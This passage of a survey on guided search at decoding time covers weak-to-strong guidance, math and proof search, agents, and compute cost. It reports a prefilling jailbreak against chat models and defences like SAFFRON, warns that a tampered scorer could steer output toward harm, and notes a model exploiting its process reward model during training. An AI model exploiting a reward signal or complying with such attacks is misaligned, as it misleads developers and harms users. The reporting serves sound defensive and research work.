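On summaries, the model scored 1.57 without guidance and 2.19 with the paper's search, a gain of 0.62. Beam search provides about half of that gain, and 90% of the gain on film reviews. The paper's abstract describes the rise on summaries as 1.89 to 2.19, where 1.89 is the score of the next-best search.

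The summarization results are the better evidence that a weak model can help a strong one. The small tuned model wrote poor summaries, yet guiding the search with its preferences improved the summaries of a much better model. However, it did not reliably rank finished summaries, since using it to choose the best of 16 gave slightly worse results than no guidance.

The reward models that scored all of these outputs had also labelled the training data for the small model that guided the search. For film reviews, a sentiment classifier labelled the training pairs and then scored the final results. For summaries, a reward model that agreed with human choices 72% of the time did both. The search did not use the reward models directly, but the small model had learned their preferences. A high score therefore shows that these preferences carried over from the small model to the large one, but it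 does not show that people would like the result.

A third task, following general instructions, used guides that other developers had trained, and two outside reward models scored the outputs. With Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version as the guide, W2S-AlignTree raised the scores of all eight large models from both reward models. It beat the other methods in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and beam search won the other four, all on models that already had instruction training.

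But the guided model sometimes scored lower than its guide. Guided search raised the untuned Llama 3 8B's score from −0.68 to −0.10 under the first judge and from −9.15 to −7.56 under the second. The small tuned model scored 0.64 and −6.13 on its own, so a user with these models would have done better to use the small one alone.

A weaker guide can also lower the quality of a good model's output. When Ding and colleagues switched to a guide with half a billion parameters, the search lowered the score in 3 of the 16 comparisons, all with large models that already had chat training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, fell from 1.45 to 1.14 under the first judge.

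Ding and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to trust a small guide. Suppose that each small model's probability for a reply is proportional to that of its large counterpart raised to the same power α:

π_small(y) ∝ π_large(y)^α

This assumption has to hold both before and after preference training. The small models' log-ratio then equals α times the large models' log-ratio plus a constant, so both rank all replies in the same order. The assumption is very strong because it implies that the small and large untuned models already agree on which of any two replies is more probable. Ding and colleagues allow for small deviations, but a search tends to find the replies where the deviation is largest.

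### Search as a defence against harmful requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can leave gaps that guided search might cover. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the reply, such as the heading of a first step, and the model continues from there. *Saffron-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which this attack succeeded every time against Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models.

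They tested whether search could stop the attack on the chat-tuned Llama 3 8B. They prefilled ten tokens of each reply and let the model write up to 32 more. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, guided the search by scoring only the new tokens. When each search method had a budget of about 90 trillion arithmetic operations (90 TFLOP), the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against MCTS. Qiu and colleagues explain that in tests of this kind, a separate language model typically judges whether a reply is harmful.

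The tree searches did worse for the same computation because they called the guard far more often. Best-of-N calls it once per complete reply, while a tree search calls it for every candidate at every step. In beam search, raising the number of candidates per partial text from 2 to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 78.1% to 56.2% but raised computation from 122 to 320 TFLOP. In MCTS, looking two steps further ahead only cut the rate from 90.6% to 87.5%. All four rates match multiples of 1/32, which suggests there were 32 test prompts, so the extra look-ahead may have stopped only one more attack.

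Qiu and colleagues conclude that more exploration makes search less efficient. Their measure is

Efficiency = log(compute limit / compute used) / attack success rate

With a limit of 500 TFLOP, beam search scores 1.80 with two candidates and 0.80 with four. The researchers choose this limit, and above about 3,800 TFLOP the search with four candidates would score higher. A developer who cares more about stopping attacks than about saving computation could reasonably prefer four candidates.

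They also point out that a majority vote can't be used for open-ended requests. Another likely difficulty is that Llama Guard rates the text written so far, and the first few words of a harmful reply often contain nothing harmful. Early ratings would then give the search little basis for choosing among continuations.

Their remedy, SAFFRON, makes scoring cheaper. Its reward model reads a partial text once and outputs a separate score for every possible next token, so 20 candidates need one call instead of 20. To train it, Qiu and colleagues had Llama Guard score 4 million beginnings of chatbot conversations, and then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard to minimise

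Loss = (M(s)_a − R(sa))²

Here, s is a partial text, a is the token that follows it in the training data, R is Llama Guard's score for the text with that token added, and M(s)_a is the new model's prediction of that score. Training never corrects the predictions for tokens that did not follow s, so the search also has a rule against exploring tokens far from the training data. Qiu and colleagues report that SAFFRON beats best-of-N by a considerable margin. But the new model learns to imitate Llama Guard, so it will tend to repeat Llama Guard's consistent mistakes.

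### The case for and against alignment at decoding time

Guided search leaves the base model's weights unchanged, which helps developers who cannot retrain the model or who replace it often. Someone still has to train the scorer, and PPO-MCTS also needs a base model trained with PPO. Comparisons of search with preference training are mixed. When Ding and colleagues applied DPO directly to five large models, it beat W2S-AlignTree on film reviews for four of them, by 0.04 to 0.36. With Llama 3, the DPO-trained model beat DARWIN by about 10 points on AlpacaEval 2's adjusted win rate, but DARWIN scored higher on MT-Bench, 8.40 to 8.0. Mudgal and colleagues found that block selection beat the trained models on length, helpfulness and harmlessness at equal divergence from the base model. Developers can also combine search with preference training, since DARWIN and block selection each improved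 models already trained with DPO.

Search also lets an operator change the aims for each user or request, which Mudgal and colleagues see as a route to personalised alignment. This makes the scorer a target, because search works equally well for harmful aims. PPO-MCTS made text negative as readily as positive. In the small tree, guidance at strength 2 with the sign of the reward reversed raises the failure rate to 79%, from 34% without guidance. Liu and colleagues warn that a tampered value network could lead a model to write harmful text that ordinary decoding would not have produced. The scorer therefore needs as much protection as the model, since an attacker could do this to W2S-AlignTree by replacing a guide with 124 million parameters, without touching the 8-billion-parameter model.

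A faulty scorer can do similar damage without an attacker. DARWIN with the weak reward model and W2S-AlignTree with the half-billion-parameter guide both made some models perform worse than they did without search. A stronger search doesn't solve this, and can make it worse by over-optimising the faulty score. A developer can detect the problem only with a judge independent of the scorer. Of these studies' authors, only Liu and colleagues asked people to compare the outputs. Those people found smaller gains in tone than the classifier measured, and also a loss of relevance, which the classifier did not measure.

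Safety is the hardest case for all of these methods. Mudgal and colleagues observed inconsistent results when they applied alignment techniques to safety, and they advise extreme caution. Search can still add a useful layer of defence, because a separate scorer may catch a harmful reply that the model's training failed to prevent. This protection exists only while the search is running, so anyone who has the model's weights can avoid it by decoding without the search.

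## What guided search adds to reasoning

On mathematics problems and puzzles, guided search usually beats a single attempt by a wide margin. So does sampling many independent solutions and choosing the most common answer, which doesn't require scoring unfinished text. When both methods use similar amounts of compute, published results show search clearly beating sampling on some puzzles, and by a few percentage points on competition mathematics when the scorer was trained on similar reasoning. With other scorers, search often does no better than sampling, and at large compute budgets it can do worse.

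### Early results on puzzles and arithmetic

The best-known early evidence came from the Game of 24. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 propose several next equations, judge whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, and continue from the five most promising partial solutions. This search solved 74% of the games, or 45% when it kept only one partial solution. Without search, GPT-4 solved 4% in a single pass and 49% when the best of 100 attempts counted. The puzzle suits search unusually well because a solution has only three equations, and a few leftover numbers are easier to judge than half of a long argument.

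Later in 2023, Feng and colleagues replaced the prompted judgements with a learned value function, in a system called TS-LLM. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to write the steps and compared two scorers. When GPT-3.5 rated the steps, the search solved 21.0% of Game of 24 problems and 45.8% of GSM8K problems. With a value function the same size as the model writing the steps, it solved 64.8% and 52.5%. GPT-3.5 was much stronger overall, so training on the task's outcomes mattered more than general ability.

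Feng and colleagues also objected to how earlier papers compared methods. Those papers gave each method the same number of finished solutions, which ignores the many partial solutions that a search generates and discards. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens per problem in brackets. PrOntoQA is a set of logic exercises that need several deductions in a row.

| Method | GSM8K | Game of 24 | PrOntoQA |
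|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy solution | 41.4% (98) | 12.7% (76) | 48.8% (92) |
| Majority vote | 46.8% (500) | 14.6% (684) | 61.1% (273) |
| Vote weighted by a reward model | 52.3% (500) | 50.6% (684) | 83.2% (273) |
| Highest-valued step each time | 52.5% (485) | 64.8% (369) | 94.4% (126) |
| MCTS with the value function | 51.9% (561) | 63.3% (412) | 99.4% (190) |

On GSM8K, search beats a single solution by about ten points, but independent samples do just as well with the same number of tokens and a learned score. On the other two tasks, search still does clearly better and uses fewer tokens than voting.

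MCTS was worth its extra complexity mainly on longer problems. In chess endgames of up to 50 moves, it won 97% of games, compared with 68% for taking the highest-valued move each time and 74% for picking the best of several independent attempts.

### A scorer trained on long reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested search on models that reason for thousands of tokens before answering. They used it to guide a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American school contests, AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with 30 problems per edition. The search compared blocks of 4,096 tokens, ran several separate trees, and ended with a vote weighted by the value model. Every method in the table had a budget of 256 solutions, except the single attempt.

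| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 28.2% | 22.4% | 13.9% | 13.0% | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 71.0% | 38.9% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the value model | 69.6% | 45.1% | 29.1% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Guided search, then weighted vote | 72.0% | 46.7% | 31.4% | 32.8% | 45.7% |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from voting. Majority vote adds 20.3 points, weighting the votes adds 3.5, and search adds 2.5, or three problems out of 120. The reported standard deviations are 1.0 point for search and 1.4 for the weighted vote, so the gain from search alone is less certain than the combined six-point gain over majority vote. Wang and colleagues report a budget of 64 solutions for the 45.7% result in their abstract, but 256 in their results table.

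They chose the final version of the value model by its performance on AIME 2024 and tuned the block size and number of branches on the same contest. This could have raised the method's score there, but tuning is unlikely to explain its lead over majority vote, which was only 1 point on AIME 2024, compared with 7 to 8.5 points on the other three.

A further test measured the effect of guidance by running the same search with blocks picked at random, keeping the weighted vote at the end. Choosing blocks by value was more accurate across the budgets tested, and the accuracy of a mixture of random and guided trees was roughly in between.

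On one AIME problem, the value model scored two competing blocks of reasoning at 0.395 and 0.998. The problem was to find the sum of all positive integers n for which n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9). In the lower-scoring block, the language model misapplied a theorem, tried the numbers from 1 to 10, and was about to conclude that only n = 1 works. In the higher-scoring block, it used the fact that n leaves the same remainder as −2 when divided by n + 2, so the product leaves the same remainder as 3 × 1 × 13, or 39. That means n + 2 must divide 39, which gives n = 1, 11 and 37, with a sum of 49.

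Some of the gain may come from finishing within the 16,384-token limit. Up to half of the unguided solutions hit that limit, often without an answer. The value model had learned to treat such solutions as failures, and guided solutions were 12% shorter on average. With a higher limit, the advantage of search might be smaller.

The results for larger models are mixed. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 128 solutions, guided search averaged 56.4% and majority vote 50.5%. With a 14-billion-parameter model and 64 solutions, the averages were 61.0% and 59.6%, but on AIME 2025 guided search scored 59.6% and majority vote 67.0%. The majority vote was unweighted, so even the gains combine the effects of searching and of weighting the votes.

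Wang and colleagues say the 1.5-billion-parameter model's result is on par with that of OpenAI's o3-mini, which averaged 41.0%. But o3-mini made only one attempt per problem. Its score may also be unusually low, as the older o1-mini's 45.7% on the same test suggests. DeepSeek-R1 allows a fairer comparison because its size is public. The paper estimates that generating 256 full-length solutions with the small model takes as much computation as generating about ten with DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 60.8% with one solution per problem.

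### A process reward model that added nothing

Cinquin and colleagues tested search with a process reward model (PRM) and found no benefit. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model wrote the solutions, and a PRM from the same family scored the steps. The table gives average accuracy over 23 sets of problems, from grade-school arithmetic to AIME 2025.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one of 8 solutions correct | 79.8% |
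| Best of 8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search with four beams | 71.9% |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote over 8 | 71.4% |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |

Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they generated many more tokens. Choosing among 20 candidates at each step was no better than choosing among 6.

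Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that decides how many candidates to sample by treating sampling as a stopping problem. It draws another candidate only if the expected rise in the best PRM score exceeds a fixed threshold. The best version reached 71.4% accuracy. Raising the PRM score at each step therefore helped accuracy little.

The PRM also sometimes failed to pick a correct solution from the finished ones. On average, at least one of the eight solutions was correct in 79.8% of problems, but accuracy was about seven points lower when the PRM chose among them. That was only 1.3 points better than majority vote.

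The correlation between PRM scores and final correctness is about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues attribute this drop to the PRM's failure to judge which early steps deserve credit. But even an exact value function would show a drop, because the outcome is still undecided at an early step. In the small tree, exact scores have a correlation of 0.41 with success after the first token and 1 at the end. The PRM's 0.5 near the end is more worrying, since a perfect scorer would be close to 1 there. The PRM's training included GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, and the correlation was higher on these two than on the other sets.

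Among the tree searches, MCTS had the best average rank across the problem sets. This version of MCTS completed each solution before scoring it, so it used only the PRM's most reliable scores. Best-first search depends most on the early scores, which helps explain why it did so badly.

### More candidates and fewer correct solutions

The benefit of search also depends on the budget. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independent sampling on two 7-billion-parameter models as the number of finished solutions rose from 1 to 32. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The beam search used either a scorer that predicted the chance of a correct final answer or a PRM.

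On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model (PRM) led sampling by more than 20 points when each produced one finished solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, sampling overtook the search guided by predicted outcomes at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The search lost even though it generated far more text than sampling, with eight candidates sampled per step for every solution it kept.

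The reversal was worse on harder problems. The table shows the coverage of outcome-guided search on MATH minus that of sampling, in percentage points. Neither the model nor the scorer was trained on problems of the level in the last row.

| Difficulty | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, without training at that level | +1.2 | −32.8 |

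To find the cause, Yu and colleagues took the partial solutions from the searches and completed each one up to 16 times. If any completion was correct, they counted the partial solution as viable. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the scorer had dropped every viable partial solution at some step. In the other 11% to 23%, the model had failed to write a usable step. The scorer problem was worst when few candidates were viable and the search depended most on the scorer.

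Replacing strict ranking with a random draw that favoured high scores raised the share of selection steps that kept a live partial solution by 3 to 6 percentage points on MATH, and by 5 to 12 points on problems of unfamiliar difficulty. On the unfamiliar problems, a draw that followed the scores loosely generally helped more than one that followed them closely. These figures describe single selection steps, so they don't establish how many more problems a complete search would solve, but they do support the argument for sampling methods such as particle filtering.

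### Why the results differ

The choice of scorer explains a large part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' search averaged 45.7% with their own value model but only 40.2% with the Qwen PRM that Cinquin and colleagues used, barely above the 39.7% for majority vote. With a second public PRM, it reached 41.6%. Neither PRM had been trained on the long, self-correcting solutions that DeepSeek models write.

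Their own Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on such solutions, reached 42.3% even though it learned only from comparisons of finished ones. Familiar training data seems to matter more than whether the labels apply to steps. But familiarity wasn't enough for Cinquin and colleagues, whose PRM came from the same family as the model it scored. Its labels record whether each step is correct, not whether it is promising.

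Block size matters because the search can discard the best partial solution each time it makes a choice. If a scorer drops every good candidate at 5% of its choices, the search still has a good candidate 90% of the time after two choices, but only 36% of the time after 20. Wang and colleagues' search made only about two choices per solution, whereas Cinquin and colleagues and Yu and colleagues scored every step.

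The method of choosing the final answer can affect how much the scorer's mistakes matter. Wang and colleagues found that search helped when they combined the finished solutions by a weighted vote, but not when they returned the highest-scoring one. Cinquin and colleagues used the PRM both to guide the search and to choose the final solution, so a solution it overrated during the search could also be chosen at the end.

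Search can keep improving up to 256 solutions in one study and fall behind at 32 in another because the studies measure success differently. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a set of 256 independent solutions will include a correct one 92% of the time, but a majority vote will almost never choose it. A search that produces common correct answers more often but loses the rare ones will do better in a vote and worse on coverage. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 256 unguided solutions from the small model included a correct one for 63.9% of the problems, and no method that had to choose a single answer came close to that rate.

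Partial solutions are easier to score in some tasks than in others. In the Game of 24 and PrOntoQA, a bad early step usually ruins the solution, and the remaining numbers or rules summarize the current state compactly. Long mathematical arguments are harder to score because they can recover from a mistake, or contain one that nobody could detect until much later.

### Proofs and programs

When a reliable proof checker such as Lean can confirm a correct proof, one success among many attempts is enough, so the most important measure is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt succeeds. Independent sampling also benefits from the checker, so a search is useful only if it finds proofs that sampling would miss. Pruning is particularly risky here because the checker can't confirm a proof that the search never finished.

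Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, began with a case where sampling had stalled. An 8-billion-parameter prover called Kimina solved 10 of the 660 university competition problems in PutnamBench with 64 attempts at each. With 256 attempts it still solved 10. Their method searches over complete proofs:

1. Choose either the original problem or an earlier failed proof.
2. If the choice is the problem, write a new proof. If it is a failed proof, write a repaired version using Lean's error messages.
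3. Check the result with Lean. Stop if it is correct, and otherwise add it to the tree as another failed proof.

A value model scores each node in the search tree, which is either the problem or a failed proof, and the program chooses which node to continue from with probability proportional to exp(score). It therefore never rules out a branch or a fresh start from the problem. The value model learned from pairs of nodes, with later attempts ranked above earlier ones on a path that ended in a correct proof, and attempts that never led to one ranked below starting again.

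Error messages are useful guides because many different proofs fail in similar ways. Li and colleagues found that three kinds of message accounted for 52% of Kimina's errors on one set of problems, and five kinds for 55% on PutnamBench. One common error is using a name that Lean does not recognise. A model that learns to repair such an error in one proof can often repair it in another. Each repair uses only the latest attempt and its messages, so the prompt doesn't grow with every failure.

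Li and colleagues report improvements for both Kimina and a 32-billion-parameter prover, and the best public results on PutnamBench for models of about those sizes with comparable budgets. Search accounts for only part of these gains, because they also trained the provers to repair proofs, starting from examples in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had explained how to get from a failed proof to a correct one.

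For programs, unit tests and running times take the place of Lean. A learned score can be a poor substitute for running the code, as Ou and colleagues found on the easiest tasks in their MaxCode experiments.

### Agents that look things up

An agent alternates between writing a request and reading the result, which gives search a natural unit. *KARL* (2026), by Databricks AI Research, applies Wang and colleagues' method to an agent that answers questions from a collection of documents. At every step the agent writes two candidate actions, such as two search queries. A 4-billion-parameter value model picks one, and only that one runs. The program builds several complete attempts this way and takes a vote weighted by the value model.

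The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, where each question describes a person or thing through clues scattered across about 100,000 documents. Reinforcement learning on this task had already raised the agent's score from 44.7% to 59.6%. Value-guided search with 17 attempts raised it to 70.4%. The searches also retrieved more of the relevant documents, although the value model was trained only on whether final answers were correct. A weighted vote over the attempts again worked better than a plain majority vote or choosing the highest-scoring attempt.

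A simpler method, which Databricks calls parallel thinking, did almost as well. The agent makes several independent attempts, reads the answers, and writes a final one, searching for more documents if it needs them. The score for a version of the agent trained on two tasks rose from 58.5% to 67.5% with 10 attempts and to 69.5% with 20.

*KARL* presents value-guided search as stronger than parallel thinking on this benchmark, but the evidence is weak. The test had 230 questions, so the 0.9-point difference is two questions, and each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The two methods also ran on different versions of the agent. Guided search generated two candidates at every step of 17 attempts, roughly as much text as 34 ordinary attempts, while parallel thinking used 20 attempts and a short final stage.

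Parallel thinking also works on a wider range of tasks, because it doesn't require answers that a program can match and count. Databricks used it on all six tasks in its benchmark, including medical reports and questions about internal company notes. In 23.7% of cases on the company notes, the final answer was better than all five answers it drew on. Selection and voting cannot produce this improvement, since they can only return one of the existing answers.

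### Reasoning with few model calls

When a program can make only a few model calls, scoring uses a large share of them. Pendurkar and Sharon measured the advantage of dropping the scorer. They compared Levin tree search, which ranks partial solutions by their length and their probability under the base model, with a depth-first search that usually also asked the model whether each step was valid. Each request for a rating counted toward the limit on calls. The tasks were PrOntoQA, sorting five numbers by swaps, and Blocksworld, in which the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks.

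Levin tree search was more accurate in 21 of 28 comparisons and tied in the other seven. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it solved 70.4% of PrOntoQA problems, compared with 49.0% for depth-first search. On the shortest Blocksworld problems, the figures were 33.3% and 20.0%. Part of the advantage is that Levin tree search switches to another opening as soon as the current line becomes too improbable, while depth-first search follows one opening and often reaches a wrong final answer before it tries another.

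The experiments compare one tree search only with other tree searches, so they don't show whether sampling answers independently and taking a vote would have done as well. Search also failed when the model was too weak for the task. With a 3-billion-parameter model, neither method solved any of the Blocksworld problems that needed 10 or 12 steps. Pendurkar and Sharon left out the Game of 24 because their smallest model wrote invalid steps more than 40% of the time.

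### Models that search within one text

The strongest models of late 2026 learn through reinforcement learning to explore alternatives within a single long text, which does some of the work of an outside search. Comparisons from 2025 already showed the benefit of this training. On the contests that Wang and colleagues used, OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 69.8% with one attempt per problem, while guided search with the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 61.0% with 64 attempts. Contests at the level of AIME no longer challenge the leading models, so these results are weak evidence of how much search would add to them.

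The DeepSeek-R1 paper helps explain why developers put more effort into training. It gives three reasons DeepSeek abandoned process reward models (PRMs). Steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and they were hard to label accurately at a large scale. The language model also learned to exploit the PRM during reinforcement learning, and retraining the PRM to prevent this took more resources and complicated the process.

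The developers modeled their attempt at MCTS on AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself. The language model divided its answers into parts, a value model guided a search over those parts, and the answers the search found became training data for both models. But text has far more possible continuations at each step than chess has moves. The developers limited the number of branches at each node, which left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. They also could not train a value model accurate enough to keep improving the language model.

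These failures concern search as a way of training. The same paper accepts that a PRM can help rank finished answers or guide a search, and that MCTS can improve answers when a good value model already exists. Wang and colleagues' results fit that view. Their method used blocks of fixed length, which avoided the problem of defining steps, and trained the value model once instead of updating it together with the language model.

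Search can also add to the gains from reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model further with PPO and found that guided search still beat both kinds of vote. The training made the model more accurate on single attempts but its outputs less varied. On two of the four contests, the original model was more likely than the trained one to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts.

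Outsiders cannot easily tell how much explicit search the leading systems use. A provider can run several attempts and show only one answer, and benchmark scores, such as those *KARL* reports for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, do not reveal whether this happened. The clearest public examples come from Google DeepMind and rely on automatic checks. Its AlphaProof system, announced in 2024, used tree search to find formal proofs in Lean, and AlphaEvolve, from 2025, repeatedly revised programs and kept those that scored well in tests. Google also describes Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models, as exploring several solutions at once and combining them. By that description, it resembles parallel thinking more than a tree search guided by a value function.

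## What the search costs, and training its results into the model

A guided search generates and scores a lot of text that the reader never sees. Developers can run the search on every request, or run it in advance and train the model on the results.

### Four kinds of cost

In their August 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues divide the cost of a search into running the base model, running the scorer, running outside checks, and waiting. They estimate the arithmetic for a problem x as

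C_total(x) ≈ 2 P_policy T_policy(x) + 2 P_eval T_eval(x) + C_verify(x)

P is the number of parameters in the base model (policy) or the scorer (eval), and T is the number of tokens that model processes, including those on branches the search later drops. The factor of 2 is there because a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. C_verify covers running programs such as unit tests and proof checkers. Waiting time should be reported separately, because the same arithmetic can take seconds or minutes depending on how much of it runs in parallel.

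A comparison that counts only generated tokens leaves out the scoring. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) counts both the tokens the base model generates and those used for scoring, but not the one-off work of collecting the data used to fit its controller.

Search can require a lot of one-off computation. Wang and colleagues trained their value model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 35.7 billion tokens in each of five passes. This took about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Models of that size would need about as many operations to generate and score 256 full-length solutions to each of 64,000 problems.

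Wei and colleagues suggest spending roughly 20% to 30% of decoding computation on evaluation. A scorer that processes every generated token once falls in this range if it has about a third as many parameters as the base model. If the two are the same size, scoring takes half of the total.

### Why token-level MCTS is about 2S times slower

Ordinary sampling runs the base model once per token. PPO-MCTS runs S simulations per token, and each simulation normally runs both the base model and the value network once. If the two networks are the same size, this makes 2S runs instead of one, so Liu and colleagues' naive estimate is that the search is 2S times slower, or 100 times slower with 50 simulations. A value network a tenth as large would lower the factor to 55.

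Caching reduces the computation for tree search and ordinary sampling by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same. A language model can store its intermediate results for the text it has already processed, so it only has to process the newest token. Without this cache, generating 256 tokens would mean processing 1 + 2 + … + 256 = 32,896 tokens.

Reusing the subtree below each chosen token reduces the slowdown. In the four-simulation example on the small tree, the search evaluated A, B and B-b1, so picking B keeps two of the three nodes. Liu and colleagues put the minimum number of nodes kept at S/k, rounded up, where k is the number of children per node. With S and k both at 50, that is only one node, but they say the number is usually much higher. If half of the nodes were kept each time and the program ran only enough simulations to replace the rest, the slowdown would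 fall from 100 to 50.

### Three methods with the same budget

Suppose a reply has 256 tokens, the scorer is as large as the base model, both use caches, and the program doesn't reuse subtrees. The compute needed to read the prompt is small enough to ignore. PPO-MCTS with 50 simulations per token then processes 12,800 tokens with each model. Best-of-50 takes the same amount of compute, as does block selection with 50 candidates for each of eight 32-token blocks.

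| | Best-of-50 | Block selection, K = 50 | Token-level MCTS, S = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed by the base model | 12,800 | 12,800 | 12,800 |
| Tokens processed by the scorer | 12,800 | 12,800 | 12,800 |
| Choices that shape the reply | 1 | 8 | 256 |
| Steps that must run one after another | 257 | 264 | 12,800 |

The last row assumes the hardware can process 50 texts at once and MCTS runs its two networks in parallel. If each step takes 20 milliseconds, best-of-50 and block selection both finish in about 5 seconds, while MCTS takes more than 4 minutes.

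Best-of-50 and block selection with 50 candidates per block use the same amount of computation, but the bound on divergence from the base model is 2.9 nats for best-of-50 and 23.5 nats for block selection. Three candidates per block would give a bound of 3.5 nats, close to that of best-of-50, with 6% of the computation. Block selection can therefore apply moderate guidance with little computation, provided that the scorer can judge unfinished replies.

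### Scoring at the end of long blocks

Wang and colleagues call the computation for scoring negligible because their search scores a solution only once every 4,096 tokens. Generating a solution of 16,384 tokens with their smallest model takes 2 × 1.5 billion × 16,384, or about 49.1 trillion, operations. The value model runs at most four times per solution, which they count as 12 billion operations, or 0.024% of the operations for generation.

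The value model is a separate network that has to process the whole solution, but this count includes only one token per score. Even with a cache, processing 16,384 tokens takes another 49.1 trillion operations, as much as generating them. The overhead is under 1% only if the scorer can reuse the base model's internal states, for example as a small extra output layer. With the 7-billion-parameter process reward models that Wang and colleagues also tested, scoring would take nearly five times as much arithmetic as generation. When the small value model guides the 14-billion-parameter model, scoring adds about 11% to the arithmetic of generation.

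Scoring still adds little waiting time, because the scorer can process all the tokens of a block in parallel, whereas the base model has to generate them one after another. Long blocks therefore remain practical. But the scorer's arithmetic changes the comparison with plain majority vote, which needs no scorer. Search with 256 solutions from the smallest model takes about as much arithmetic as a plain vote over 512. The comparison with the weighted vote does not change, since that method also has to score every solution.

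### Why tree search is hard to run in parallel

A program with enough hardware can generate 50 independent replies in about the time it takes to generate one. Block selection can also generate its candidates in parallel, but it has to finish all of them before it chooses. When the blocks are reasoning steps of different lengths, each choice has to wait for the longest step.

MCTS is harder to speed up because each simulation uses the visit counts and values left by the previous one. In the small tree, the second simulation goes to B only because the first lowered A's score. If the program started both at once, both would go to A, and the second would repeat the work of the first. Game-playing programs often lower a node's score temporarily while a simulation is using it, which spreads out parallel simulations but changes the order of the search. A provider can search for many users at once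 to keep its hardware busy, but this doesn't shorten any one user's wait.

Generating candidates faster also helps. *Accelerating Large Language Model Reasoning via Speculative Search* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpecSearch, which uses a small model alongside the large one to produce candidate steps. SpecSearch was up to 2.12 times as fast as existing approaches, with reasoning of comparable quality, though this gain is small next to a hundredfold slowdown.

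### Running the search in advance

A developer can avoid most of the cost at decoding time by training the model on the results of a search. The usual loop has four steps:

1. Search for answers to a set of training problems with the current model.
2. Label the answers, or the branches of the trees, as good or bad.
3. Train the model to produce the good ones, or to prefer them to the bad ones.
4. Repeat with the new model.

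Wei and colleagues contrast using reward in search with using it in training. During a search, the program uses the reward to guide the answer to one problem, then discards the reward. In training, the reward changes the model's weights and so affects every later answer. This can teach the model a skill that carries over to new problems, but it can also damage abilities the model already had.

Whether this saves computation depends on how often people use the model. Suppose that a search takes 100 times as much computation as an ordinary answer, and that the developer searches for 10,000 training answers. If the trained model can then match the search in a single attempt, it has to give about 10,100 answers to save as much computation as those searches used. Training the model and each further round of the loop increase this number.

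The labelling step can separate right answers from wrong ones and also give the model examples of how to recover from a mistake. Wei and colleagues describe Agent-R, in which the model examines its own failed attempt and identifies the first mistaken action. The program keeps everything before that action and adds the ending of a successful attempt.

Retro-Search, another method in their survey, aims for shorter solutions. It finds places where the model changed its approach, often marked by a word like "Alternatively", and generates continuations that keep to the earlier approach. A correct path with n steps left has a value of γⁿ, where γ is less than 1, and an incorrect path has a value of 0. If γ is 0.9, a correct path has a value of 0.59 with five steps left and 0.35 with ten. The new path replaces the old one only if its value is higher.

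Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe loops that run without continuous human supervision. The model helps gather data, select examples and refine its answers, while automatic evaluation monitors its progress. They note that each round builds on and amplifies the results of earlier rounds.

### TSLM: training on complete trees

Most training on search results uses only the successful paths. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) trains a model on whole trees, including the branches that fail. Its system, Tree-Structured Language Modeling, marks each possible step as worth continuing, a dead end or the goal. The model learns to write these markers by ordinary next-token prediction.

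At decoding time, the model lists several possible next steps, each with its marker. A program copies every step worth continuing into a separate context and has the model extend it. The program stops when it reaches a goal marker or when no branches remain. When the model writes each option, its context includes the earlier options, which helps it avoid the repetition found in independent samples, but not unrelated branches. The model still writes one token at a time, and the program calls it separately for different branches, although the paper sometimes describes this as a single forward pass.

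For puzzles with fixed rules, a program can generate the training trees. For GSM8K and PrOntoQA, Kim and colleagues sampled trees from a language model, inserted the known solution as one branch and removed duplicates. They then trained Llama 3 8B in several ways. In the table, "grids" are mazes where the model must find the shortest path, and they trained it only on mazes up to 10 × 10.

| Task | Trained on correct solutions | Trained on whole searches as one text | TSLM | Tree of Thoughts, any of 100 endings |
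|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17.0% | 47.0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| Grids up to 10 × 10 | 78.2% | 99.7% | 100% | 95.0% |
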